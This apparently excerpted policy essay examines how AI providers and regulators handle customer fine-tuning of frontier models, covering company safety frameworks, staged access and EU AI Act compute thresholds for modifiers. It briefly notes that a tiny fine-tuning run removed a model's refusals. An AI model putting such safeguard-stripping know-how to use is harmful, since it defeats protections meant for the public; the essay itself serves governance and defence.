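Approval works best with a small number of customers. OpenAI's private beta for GPT-5 had dozens, few enough for staff to look at each one. OpenAI counts "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard against malicious users. To use it, OpenAI must argue that the people with access won't use the model to cause severe harm. This is plausible for a known hospital or bank, but an identity check alone can't support the same claim about a hundred thousand customers.

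Offering fine-tuning only on older models ends the wait automatically. If customers may fine-tune a model once an open-weight model matches it, outsiders can see roughly when access should open. But the provider would then rely on the least cautious developer to decide when fine-tuning is acceptable. Customers would also get each model late in its life, and OpenAI's recent retirements show that they might have little time to use it.

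A provider can restrict training by fixing the method and adding its own protections, such as penalties that preserve the model's refusals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar pledge by NVIDIA for its NeMo customisation software, to restrict "at-will fine tuning of frontier AI models without safeguards". The same assessment gave NVIDIA 0% for evidence that its containment measures, including this one, would be sufficient. The pledge is still notable because NVIDIA supports open weights.

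A provider could combine these arrangements by letting evaluators fine-tune a new model first, then admitting a few vetted customers, and opening the service to everyone once the model passed a stated test. This would address the complaint that the wait has no end and give researchers and evaluators access while their findings could still change the decision. The test would have to include fine-tuned versions of the model, and somebody other than the provider should probably check the results. A provider under commercial pressure might set an easy test, and one that wanted the hardware for something else could use a hard test as an excuse to keep the service closed.

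### What the companies' safety frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for preventing the most serious harms from their models. OpenAI's has the most direct rule on fine-tuning. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, lists "enabling finetuning" as an example of a significant change in how a model is deployed. OpenAI has to review the model again if the change means that earlier reports on its abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply, and if the model could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks those reports don't address.

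OpenAI's staff then test the model and send the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If the model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. OpenAI has therefore committed to a conditional delay, but it hasn't ruled out fine-tuning of a High model.

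OpenAI also commits to matching its tests to the access that attackers would have, such as by fine-tuning a model during testing if it plans to release the weights. The same principle should apply when customers can fine-tune on OpenAI's servers, although OpenAI doesn't give that example. When OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has found to be below High, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in ability.

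A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Critical is the level above High, for dangers of a new kind. OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, find that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An open-weight release could therefore make it easier for OpenAI to open access to fine-tuning, but couldn't justify dropping all its safeguards.

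The framework was still in use in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Even a modest gain from fine-tuning could matter for a model near the Critical threshold.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but the mitigations attached to them include no specific rule on fine-tuning by customers. Anthropic discusses changes to its models mainly as something that thieves or insiders might do without permission. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces", which would presumably include a fine-tuning service.

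That recommendation binds Anthropic only under certain conditions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, reasoning that a company that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful ones. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

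Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and the change could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The rule doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers, and a typical fine-tuning job wouldn't meet both conditions. Google DeepMind does say that its tests should account for the systems people are likely to build with a model. It may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, which could allow a vetted trial of fine-tuning.

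### Who answers for a model after someone else changes it

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and sells the result. The original developer didn't make the changes, and the company may know little about how the developer trained the model. Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with this:

- They can regulate the people who modify models. This targets whoever added the risk, but there are a great many modifiers, and some lack the information to test their own changes.
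- They can require original developers to guard against modification. This involves far fewer companies, but developers can't predict every change and might forbid useful ones.
- They can add no new regulation, and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules on liability. This is the least burdensome choice and may not be enough.

They recommend starting with guidance. They say any new regulation should include duties on original developers, and should cover modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

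The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes, the Act doesn't specify which modifications create a new model with a new provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

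Few businesses come anywhere near that amount. With the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so a business that trained all the weights would count as a provider only if it used more than 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning this model on 10 billion tokens, the amount of case law OpenAI used for the legal company Harvey, would take only 0.2% of the threshold.

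Modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how many operations it took to train the original model use a fixed threshold. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models), and about 3.3 × 10²² if it isn't. Modifiers can therefore face a stricter threshold when the original developer keeps the training figure secret. For example, if a systemic-risk model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier who knew this would have a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵, six times the fixed one.

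A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification and publish a summary of the data used for it, but doesn't have to document the original model's training. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for such models, including evaluating the model and protecting it against cyberattack.

Responsibility for hosted fine-tuning is less clear. The European Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model, and says control of the weights may be an important factor. By that reasoning, OpenAI would often remain responsible for models customers fine-tuned on its servers. This gives a cautious provider another reason to limit the service.

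A computing threshold can miss dangerous modifications because removing safeguards takes so little computing, as the ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Lawyers writing on Technology's Legal Edge had also seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models can do with fairly small datasets. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could perhaps still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test for deciding which modifications are substantial.

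The high threshold does spare small businesses. The law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* that it would be unfair, and would discourage innovation, to put duties on people who modify a model when its original provider doesn't yet have any. By contrast, *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, calls providers' duties manageable. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion, and says it may change its approach as modifiers use more computing power.

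The guidelines justify moving the duties to those who make large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. That suggests the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the loss of refusals after a short training run. If regulators read the guidelines this way, the companies that built the strongest models would be responsible for most everyday fine-tuning of them.

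The EU's 2026 revision of the AI Act appears to have left the rule on modifiers unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, and none concerns people who modify general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The revision also bans AI systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers had until 2 December to comply. That ban depends on a system's purpose and protections, so it would apply to someone who fine-tuned a model to make such images and sold it, even if they used little computing.

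US state laws draw on the companies' own promises. GovAI describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the California law. The framework commits OpenAI to taking account of a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safety measures. Opening a model to fine-tuning would change that strategy, but the commitment lets OpenAI decide which measures the change requires.
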